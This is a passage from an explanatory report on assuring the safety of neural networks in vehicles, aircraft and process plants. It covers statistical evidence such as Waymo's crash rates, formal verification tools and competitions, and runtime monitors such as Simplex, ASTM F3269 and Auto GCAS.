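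For a trained network, 90% confidence that it will never fail would be hard to defend. A pedestrian detector that misses some people in its own test set, for example, has already failed. The assessor can instead claim confidence that the system meets an engineering goal, meaning that its probability of failure is below some small number. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses this weaker claim.

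An assessor's prior confidence in a car's safety can considerably reduce the test mileage required. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the conservative method requires 69 million miles, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. This advantage disappears if people die during testing. With 43 deaths, the conservative method needs 10 to 20 times more miles than the other methods, because the deaths contradict the assessor's initial belief.

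Bloomfield and Rushby use prior confidence to justify a gradual introduction, which they call bootstrapping. They argue that, with 95% confidence that a system has no faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. Developers could therefore test for 10,000 hours to support the first 100,000 hours in service, and use that experience to support the next period. In the worst case, the probability of surviving the 10*n* hours is about 96%. The prior alone gives 95%, so the testing adds only about one percentage point. Bootstrapping also exposes early users to more risk than later ones. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, rejects it where developers rely on accumulated experience without a sound prior, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree.

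### Millions of miles without a driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has by far the largest public record of this kind. Its researchers compared its crashes with those of human drivers in two peer-reviewed papers, one covering 7.1 million miles (2024) and the other 56.7 million (2025). In the later paper, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

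By the end of June 2026, the fleet had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo published these rates per million miles:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, since Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods.

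Chance does not plausibly explain differences this large. At the human rate, the fleet would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, but it had about 183. Assuming the human rate is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the interval is wider, roughly 85% to 99%, because the fleet had only about three, compared with an expected 58.

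The results also vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes in Waymo's record. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault, and a car can do less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid running into someone.

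Comparing two groups of drivers can mislead if the groups differ in other ways. People do not report every crash, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that police data omit 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The cities in the comparison have little snow, so the results are weak evidence about winter driving. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, so it is a fair measure of what the taxis replace but a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Comparisons based on insurance claims address part of this problem.

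*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), offers a partly independent check. American insurers fund the institute, and Waymo lists it among its research partners. IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

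Neither analysis shows how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure assumes no deaths and uses a national death rate that includes freeways. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

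Individual cities provide even less data. In a June 2026 update, Waymo calculated that average human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the company's first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Waymo's cars had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 30% chance of also having none.

Crash counts also leave out bad decisions that happen to end well. The combined mileage spans many software versions, so it describes the average of past systems better than the one now on the road. Waymo uses other tests and a safety case, not this comparison, to decide in advance whether a new version is safe enough to release.

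### Simulated encounters

Most miles are uneventful and reveal little about how a car handles danger. Developers can get more information from simulation by running only the dangerous situations and then adjusting for how rarely they occur.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles, and the developers want fewer than one resulting collision in 100 million miles. The car can then fail in no more than one encounter in 1,000. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 300 million miles, but in simulation it takes 2,995 varied encounters without a collision, which a group of computers could run in a day.

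Developers can also simulate ordinary driving with dangerous events made more common than they really are, then give each crash proportionally less weight. This technique is called importance sampling. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) instead describes software that searches simulations for likely sequences of events that end in a crash. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the number of failures it finds is not an estimate of how often they would happen on the road, because the search is designed to look for them.

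The estimate from simulated encounters depends on knowing how often the encounters occur and which situations to include, and simulation can supply neither. If pedestrians actually step out once in 10,000 miles, the collision rate is ten times higher than the developers calculated, however many encounters they ran. The estimate also treats situations that nobody thought to include as if they never happen.

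The other is realism. A network may detect a computer-generated pedestrian from a sharp outline that real people in the rain do not have. The developers can check for this by staging some of the same encounters on a test track and comparing the results, but the check covers only the encounters they stage. The furnace trip is much easier to simulate, because engineers can feed a realistic pressure signal directly into it without having to imitate the appearance of a street.

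Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about crashes that people cause, but it cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make, because records of human crashes don't include them.

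### From a missed image to a missed sign

Developers usually measure a network by its error rate on individual images, but a safety assessment needs the rate of a hazardous event. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive one from the other, using the example of an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A neural network checks images from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas, and the system alerts the crew if it finds one. Pai analyses the alert but not the automatic braking.

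Pai starts from the hazard of a missing or faulty alert. This counts as a minor failure, limited to one in 1,000 flight hours, because pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves. An earlier safety assessment had divided that limit among the parts of the system and allowed the network 4 failures in 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure and limits the probability of missing each sign to 0.0002.

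The system takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign only if the network fails on seven or more. If each image has the same, independent probability of a miss, the binomial distribution gives the probability of seven or more misses in 12. That probability reaches the limit of 0.0002 when the network misses the sign in about 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives a probability of about 0.00005, or one missed sign in 20,000, a quarter of the limit.

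Pai allows a margin of 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, in measuring the network's error rate. A standard statistical bound shows that with 26,393 independent test images, there is at most a one in 1,000 chance that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than that margin.

The weak point is the assumption that the images fail independently. Successive images show the same sign in the same light, so glare that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case where all 12 images succeed or fail together, the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Even if glare hides the sign in every image on only one approach in 1,000, the system misses signs at five times the limit, while the error rate per image rises only from 10% to about 10.1%.

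Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and assumes independence only to set the requirements. To verify the requirements, developers need test data with realistic sequences. The most direct test would treat each approach to a sign as one demand. By the zero-failure rule, developers would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit.

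Pai also leaves false alarms for later work and notes that this makes the current requirements too optimistic. Developers could reduce missed signs by confirming a sign after four detections instead of six, but the system would then be more likely to warn the crew about signs that are not there. A crew that gets frequent false warnings may start to ignore them.

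## The case for mathematical proof

Tests cover a sample of inputs, and a network can fail on an input that lies between two tested ones. Formal-methods researchers, who use logic and mathematics to check designs, prefer a proof that covers every input in a defined set. If engineers prove that the furnace network never raises the fuel flow while the tubes are above a certain temperature, the result holds for every combination of readings in that set, including those that occur once in a century. The engineers also don't need to know the operational profile, because the result holds however often each input occurs.

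*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) makes the case for mathematical proof using the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distance, angle and speed vary continuously, so there are always untested values between the tested ones.

### Splitting a network into linear cases

Engineers call a calculation that replaces a negative total with zero a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. ReLU(*z*) is 0 when *z* is negative, and *z* otherwise. A very small network might have one input, *x*, and two such units:

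*y* = ReLU(*x* − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − *x*), with *x* between 0 and 1

Suppose the engineers claim that *y* never exceeds 0.6. Testing a thousand random values of *x* would turn up no counterexample, but it would not prove the claim. The simplest method of proof, interval bounds, tracks the smallest and largest value each unit can produce. Since *x* − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the first unit produces a value between 0 and 0.5, and so does the second. Adding the two maximums gives *y* ≤ 1, which is too loose to prove the claim. The first unit reaches 0.5 only when *x* is 1, and the second only when *x* is 0, but the intervals do not record that both units depend on the same *x*.

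Splitting the problem at *x* = 0.5 solves this. In the lower half, the first unit is zero and *y* = 0.5 − *x*. In the upper half, the second unit is zero and *y* = *x* − 0.5. In both cases *y* is at most 0.5, and the halves cover every *x*, which proves the claim. If the claim had been *y* ≤ 0.4, the same analysis would have produced a counterexample at *x* = 0, where *y* is 0.5.

Each half contains only a straight-line formula. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the same is true of larger networks, because apart from units like these, they consist of linear equations, which standard software handles easily. The difficulty is the number of cases. Two units have four on/off combinations, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is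 fast for every network.

### How the tools avoid most of the cases

Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, searches for a violation of the claim by looking for values that satisfy both the network's equations and the opposite of the claim, in this example *y* > 0.6. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows values that don't fit the ReLU function. It then corrects the mismatches one by one, using an extended version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems.

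Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only after correcting it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, so it does not need to split a unit whose input can no longer be negative. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. If the program finds values that fit, they are a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no violation exists and the claim is proved.

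Most of the best current tools use bound propagation, which replaces the intervals with straight lines that depend on the input. In the small network, the first unit's output never exceeds 0.5*x*, and the second's never exceeds 0.5 − 0.5*x*. Adding these bounds cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 0.5, which proves the claim without splitting.

In a network with many layers, the gaps between the lines and the true outputs accumulate, and the final bound may be too loose to prove the claim. If so, the tool divides the problem in two, usually by splitting one unit or the range of one input, and calculates new bounds for each part. It discards any part in which the bounds prove the claim and divides the rest again. This method, called branch-and-bound, runs well on graphics processors, which can calculate the bounds for many parts at once.

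### The ACAS Xu study

ACAS Xu originally used a table of more than two gigabytes to look up what an aircraft should do, and its developers were concerned about the memory available in certified aircraft equipment. As a prototype replacement, they trained 45 networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use. The network scores five options, and the system advises the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to either side.

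Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Some applied to most of the networks and others to only one, so the table counts pairs of a property and a network.

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
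| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a given region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. With large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

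The counterexample to property 8 showed a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so in this case the proof tool confirmed a known problem. The developers planned to retrain the network.

The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to be acceptable because the property was stricter than the developers needed. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they might continue to advise it even when the intruder was far away. A proof attempt can therefore expose errors in either the specification or the network, but somebody has to decide which is wrong.

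### What current tools can prove

Reluplex took a total of about four and a half days to prove property 1 for 41 networks. The ACAS Xu networks are still part of an annual competition for verification tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The competition now checks the first four properties on all 45 networks, and the other six properties add one problem each, for a total of 186. Three tools each solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

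Eleven teams entered in 2026, compared with eight the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, on networks that ranged from about a hundred parameters (the weights and other numbers set by training) to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five sets of problems show that the size of a network is a poor guide to the difficulty:

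| Problems | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector (YOLO) | Not clearly reported | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The problems for the largest network range from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers are tiny, but they use more complicated calculations than ReLUs. In the traffic-sign networks, most of the weights can only be +1 or −1, and no tool proved any property of these networks.

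The proof tools are software and can be wrong. An unsound tool can report a proof of something false, the most dangerous mistake in this setting. The competition's organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an unfinished newcomer. These totals also include invalid counterexamples, and Agate's developer attributed its incorrect results to a last-minute bug that produced them. Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect results, although two researchers had built it in two months with an AI programming assistant.

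A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer. They can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. Its proofs may have been correct, but the designers of the problem set had removed the images for which they could easily find counterexamples, and they warned that the set might not expose unsound tools. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal is to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. An assessor of the furnace network would have good reason to ask for such a proof.

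### Repeated decisions and the real machine

The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at a time. In flight, each turn changes the situation for the next decision, and Katz and colleagues left for future work the question of whether following the advice avoids collisions. Closed-loop verification is meant to answer such questions by combining the network with a mathematical model of the plant or vehicle. A verification tool starts from a set of possible states, calculates every output the network could give, and uses the model to find every state that could follow. It repeats this process and checks whether any set contains a hazardous state.

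Suppose the furnace tubes start within 10 degrees of their target temperature. In the model, the network's corrections at least halve any deviation each minute, while disturbances add no more than 3 degrees. The tubes are therefore within 8 degrees of the target after one minute, 7 after two and 6.5 after three. The engineers only need to calculate the first step. The 8-degree range fits inside the 10-degree range, so the same reasoning applies to every later minute. The tubes never leave the original range, which engineers call invariant.

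If the tubes foul and the real disturbances grow to 6 degrees, the first step gives 11 degrees and the range is no longer invariant. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes cleaner tubes than the operating furnace has.

The competition includes some closed-loop problems, all of them small. One set checks invariance for control tasks with two to six state variables, and the best tools settled all 12, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Another concerns the stability of a quadrotor drone. The problem's designers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to imitate them, to make the problem easier for the tools. The proofs therefore apply to this approximation, and engineers would have to bound its error before applying them to a drone.

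The gap between what is proved and what happens in operation is wider for systems that use cameras. For a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, researchers used a second network to generate the images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 problems. But the results cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real taxiway may have puddles or shadows that the generator can't reproduce.

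Most proofs also assume exact numbers, while computers round them. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and so could not guarantee its results. Some newer tools allow for rounding, and engineers can also leave a margin for it. In the small network, the proven bound of 0.5 is far enough below 0.6 that rounding would not matter. However, if engineers store the weights less precisely to fit the vehicle's computer, they create a different network and need to repeat the proof on it.

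### Writing down what "correct" means

The main objection to proof is that somebody must first state the requirement mathematically. This is often possible for the furnace, because a pressure limit is a number and the network receives the pressure as an input. It is also possible for ACAS Xu, whose inputs include the distance between the aircraft. It is not possible for detecting pedestrians in images, because no formula defines which pixel values show a pedestrian.

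Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, call this the "semantic gap" and say that converting safety requirements into measurable properties of a model is a great challenge. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, note that safety requirements concern objects and the relations between them, such as the distance from a car to a person, while a vision network works on pixels. They argue that a proven property has practical value only when engineers connect it to a requirement of the whole system.

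Researchers who verify image networks usually prove local robustness as a substitute for correctness. They take an image and prove that the network's answer stays the same however the pixels change within a small limit. This helps against small disturbances such as sensor noise, but a stable answer can still be wrong. A network that answers "pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust. Similarly, if a braking network labels a wheelchair user as background, a tool may well prove that it gives the same label to every nearly identical image.

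The proofs also cover less than they seem to. If each pixel in a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are about 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible results, a number with 4,772 digits. No test could cover so many, but they are still a minute fraction of all the possible images of that size. A different pedestrian, or the same one two steps further on, is usually far outside the proven set. One set of competition problems covers camera movements, but some of these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Engineers therefore have to repeat the proof around many test images and estimate from that sample how the network will do on new ones, which raises the statistical questions that proof was meant to avoid.

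Provable robustness can also come with low accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained for it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network, trained for changes of up to 2 parts in 255 in each colour value, classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and a tool could prove that the answer stayed correct under such changes for 66.0%. For a network trained for changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A pedestrian detector with accuracy that low would be of no use on a street, even if its correct answers were provably robust.

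Defenders of proof reply that an incomplete specification can still be useful. The ACAS Xu engineers could prove that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, even though they never defined the best advice for every encounter. Furnace engineers could prove that the network never increases the fuel when there is too little air to burn it. Each proof excludes one named hazard throughout the stated range, including in rare conditions that tests would probably miss.

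This reply is convincing where the inputs are physical measurements from accurate sensors, but weaker for the vehicle. Engineers could prove that the planning software never accelerates the car towards an object reported within its stopping distance. That would rule out one kind of planning error, but it would not protect a pedestrian whom the vision network had failed to report. A list of hazards also offers no protection against those that nobody thought to include. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating proof on the components and interfaces for which engineers can specify correctness. Engineers can also prove properties of a simple monitor that overrides the AI. Another option is to use a proof as one piece of evidence in a safety case, as Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) do for robot control software in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software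 for Robots*.

The most ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), would extend proof to an AI system's effects on the world. It has three components: a world model, which predicts mathematically what the system's actions will do and how uncertain those predictions are; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability of a violation. The paper argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI, because the inputs in use may differ from those in the tests. It also acknowledges that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which is difficult for a furnace and much harder for a city street. Zheng and colleagues, who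 include one of the competition's organisers, see "severe scalability and specification challenges" in applying formal verification directly to large general-purpose models. They also warn that in open environments the link between what sensors detect and the concepts in a world model is often incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications or world models to allow for such uncertainty, but the guarantee would still not cover a hazard missing from all of them.

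## The case for automatic limits and monitoring in operation

A neural network that controls a furnace can set the fuel flow too high without hurting anyone, as long as a separate component closes the valve in time. Advocates of runtime monitoring accept that nobody can show a large network to be correct, so they focus on making the separate component simple enough for engineers to review, test and perhaps prove safe.

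Engineers can try to remove every fault before a system enters service, or accept that faults will remain and catch the resulting errors. Removing every fault requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and rely on "guards" that check its behaviour, an approach they call the dependability perspective. Supporters of the "trustworthiness" perspective instead seek confidence in the network itself through careful training and examination. Bloomfield and Rushby expect most real systems to need some of both.

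Guards also have a practical advantage over testing and proof, because a guard only has to check the furnace's current situation, while testers and provers have to deal in advance with every situation that might arise. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a design that keeps any unexpected behavior in the learned component from affecting safety.

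### A simple backup for a complex controller

Engineers call the usual design Simplex. A complex controller does the job well most of the time, a simple backup does it less well but is easier to assure, and a switching rule determines which is in control. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper and cite a later description of the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity".

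The standards body ASTM turned this pattern into a standard for uncrewed aircraft, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), places four components around the complex controller. The table applies them to the furnace.

| Component | Job | In the furnace |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Rejects invalid readings and checks that the others are consistent | Discards a tube temperature that jumps 200 degrees in a second |
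| Safety monitor | Compares behaviour with a threshold and chooses who is in control | Watches the tube temperature |
| Recovery function | Produces a known, safe output | Holds the fuel at a low setting |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one output | Sends the valve either the network's setting or the low one |

All four components need rigorous development. If a failure of the complex controller could be catastrophic, Nagarajan and colleagues would require the highest level of development assurance for the components that guard against it. Assurance work therefore shifts from the network to these smaller components. Developers should then be able to improve the network later with few changes to the aircraft's certification.

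The protection works only where the monitor can detect a problem and the recovery function can deal with it. ASTM calls this overlap "coverage". Suppose a car's radar monitor detects obstacles in any weather, but the brakes cannot stop the car in time on ice. Icy roads are then outside coverage, and designers must either add another recovery function, such as slowing down early, or keep the car off icy roads.

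*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a system that does not need an assured backup controller. The system accepts the complex controller's next command only if the backup can supply a series of commands that would keep the aircraft safe indefinitely afterwards. Otherwise, it carries out the last series that passed this check. In simulations of F-16 fighters, with a backup based on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system from the previous section, the combined system avoided collisions even though both controllers were incorrect. The safety guarantee then depends on the checking software and its model of flight.

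### Leaving room to recover

ASTM distinguishes the limit that the system must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. The threshold has to leave enough time for the recovery to finish before the system reaches the limit.

Suppose the furnace tubes must stay below 600 °C, and the network's worst possible command heats them by 0.5 degrees a second. The sensor takes 10 seconds to respond, the monitor takes 2 to confirm the reading and the valve takes 3 to close. The tubes gain 7.5 degrees in those 15 seconds. Heat stored in the furnace walls then adds another 12, and the engineers allow 5 for sensor error. The highest safe threshold is:

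600 − (0.5 × 15) − 12 − 5 = 575.5 °C

If the furnace runs most efficiently at 578 °C, the plant must run it at a lower temperature or buy a faster sensor. A sensor that responded in 2 seconds would raise the threshold to 579.5 °C.

Abrupt switching can disrupt a process, and the system may switch back and forth near the threshold. A safety filter instead restricts the controller gradually. For example, engineers could limit the rise in tube temperature per minute to a tenth of the distance from a ceiling of 575 °C. The network could then raise the temperature by up to 2 degrees a minute at 555 °C, by up to half a degree at 570 °C, and not at all at 575 °C. If the valve responds as expected, the temperature can approach the ceiling but never pass it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) introduces such filters. Rules of this kind are called control barrier functions, and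 *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes their use on the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

A vehicle monitor's threshold for braking depends on the road. At 50 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 21 metres to stop. On a wet road, where it might slow by only 4, it needs about 31 metres. If the monitor triggers braking only when an obstacle is 21 metres away, the car will hit it at about 33 km/h on the wet road. ASTM allows thresholds that change with conditions, but notes that they may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

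### A fighter that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force has used an automatic limit of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16s since 2014. It protects pilots who lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or focus too closely on a target. In ASTM's terms, the pilot is the complex controller. The system locates the aircraft by satellite and inertial navigation and finds the highest ground ahead in a digital map. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it constantly calculates the path the aircraft would take if the aircraft pulled up now. When that path is about to meet the ground, the system takes control, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot.

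Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If these were a random sample of real emergencies, the zero-failure rule would support a claim of less than one failure in about 560, but the flights were planned. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, published by the Air Force laboratory (AFRL) that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in service. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of deaths from flying a controllable F-16 into the ground.

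A count of saves leaves out needless activations, which matter because a pilot who distrusts the system may turn it off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why the system's designers gave avoiding nuisance warnings priority over recovering the aircraft, an ordering that is part of the safety design. In tests, one ground-collision system gave protection in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated conditions, but it would have intervened needlessly in over 30% of more than 8,000 recorded flights, especially near airports.

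The designers also had to decide whether the pilot could overrule the system. The test team at first let the pilot always override it, but concluded that this reduced the protection. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes a team member who saw an aircraft lose hundreds of extra feet of altitude because of a mistaken 0.3-second override.

Auto GCAS is good evidence that an automatic limit can save lives when a complex controller fails. But avoiding the ground suits a simple monitor, because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A monitor for a city street has none of these advantages.

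### How the AI's mistakes load the shutdown system

The furnace trip is an example of this arrangement in a process plant. It consists of a temperature sensor, a logic unit and a fuel valve. The term for it in IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for process plants, is a safety instrumented system. Unless engineers build the ordinary control system to the same standard, they must keep it separate enough from the trip that a failure in it cannot compromise the shutdown.

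The network's quality still matters, because the accident rate is the number of demands a year multiplied by the probability that the trip fails. Suppose the conventional controller lets the temperature reach the trip point once in ten years, and the trip fails once in 100 demands. The furnace then has 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 1,000 years. If a neural network replaces the controller and causes five demands a year, the accident rate rises fiftyfold to 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 a year, or one in 20 years.

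The second calculation also breaks the formula's assumption of no more than about one demand a year. Suppose all the trip's failures are worn-out parts that stay hidden until an annual test. A trip that is unavailable 1% of the time on average then breaks down about once in 50 years. With one demand in ten years, the engineers will probably find the fault before the furnace needs the trip, but with five a year, a demand will usually come before the test, and the accident rate is about 0.016 a year. If the failures instead come from a design mistake that 1% of demands trigger at random, the accident rate is still 0.05 a year. Either way, the furnace is much more dangerous than before, and the engineers now have to assess the trip by its dangerous failures per hour.

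ASTM tells designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function. Adelard adds that showing every permitted output is safe is not enough to justify using AI, because a random number generator kept within the same limits would pass too. The developers also have to show that the network is preferable to a conventional controller.

Nuclear plants reduce the load on their shutdown systems by adding a limitation system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that brings it back within a safe envelope while it keeps operating, and a shutdown system that provides the final assurance. If a limitation system on the furnace handled nine of every ten excursions, demands on the trip would fall from five a year to one every two years. The accident rate would be 0.005 a year, still five times the original figure,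 and the simple formula would again apply to the trip.

### Monitoring more than temperature

A temperature limit cannot show whether the network is working on an unfamiliar fuel or producing erratic settings, so Adelard's architecture for nuclear applications monitors the AI's inputs, internal state and outputs.

An environment monitor checks that the inputs are within the range in which engineers have shown the system to be safe. On the furnace, it might check the grade of crude oil and the fuel pressure. A health monitor checks inside the AI for signs of uncertainty or stress, such as an answer that changes when the input has barely changed. A behaviour monitor checks the outputs, for example by rejecting any fuel setting above a fixed maximum or any change that is too fast.

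Adelard defines three regions for deciding when these monitors should act. The operational envelope contains the conditions expected in normal use. The safe region contains the conditions in which the system remains safe, and the effective region contains those in which the supplier has found that the AI works well. The operational envelope should lie within both other regions. A furnace can leave the effective region and still be safe, for example if a new crude oil makes the network inefficient while the tubes stay cool. It can also become unsafe while the AI is still effective, if the tubes foul and overheat while the network holds its target temperature.

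A small disturbance may take the system outside its envelope but leave it inside both larger regions, and the AI may recover without help. Otherwise, the monitor has to start a recovery by moving the equipment to a safe state or handing over control. Adelard expects that a person will usually take over, because a conventional system is unlikely to be able to do the AI's whole job.

The regions are hard to define because a network can perform poorly at some points inside its effective region, and engineers may not be able to write a simple test for "suitable lighting". Adelard suggests restricting the AI to conditions that are easier to check, or changing the surroundings, for instance by installing lamps and monitoring the light level. Both approaches make the system easier to assure, but a very tight restriction removes much of the benefit of using AI.

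### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some environment monitors themselves use machine learning. An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input differs from the training data, often by using the network's own outputs and internal values. If it works, it can warn when the braking network receives an input it was not trained to recognise.

Such a detector can miss unfamiliar inputs and raise false alarms on familiar ones, and adjusting it to reduce one error usually increases the other. Suppose it catches 90% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a million images will include 100 unfamiliar ones. The detector will catch 90 of them, miss 10, and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 560 will be genuine. At 30 images a second, the car would receive more than one false alarm a second on average, so it could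 not brake for each one. The developers could make the car wait for several alarms in a row, but that uses up stopping distance, and a strange shadow may cause false alarms in every one of those images.

Adelard advises against relying heavily on these detectors. They depend on training data that matches the data in service, so they need much the same assurance as the AI they monitor. The same applies to most health monitors. Adelard also warns that an AI's "confidence" value is at best an approximation, which engineers should not treat as a probability or use to calculate reliability.

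### Shared sensors and shared blind spots

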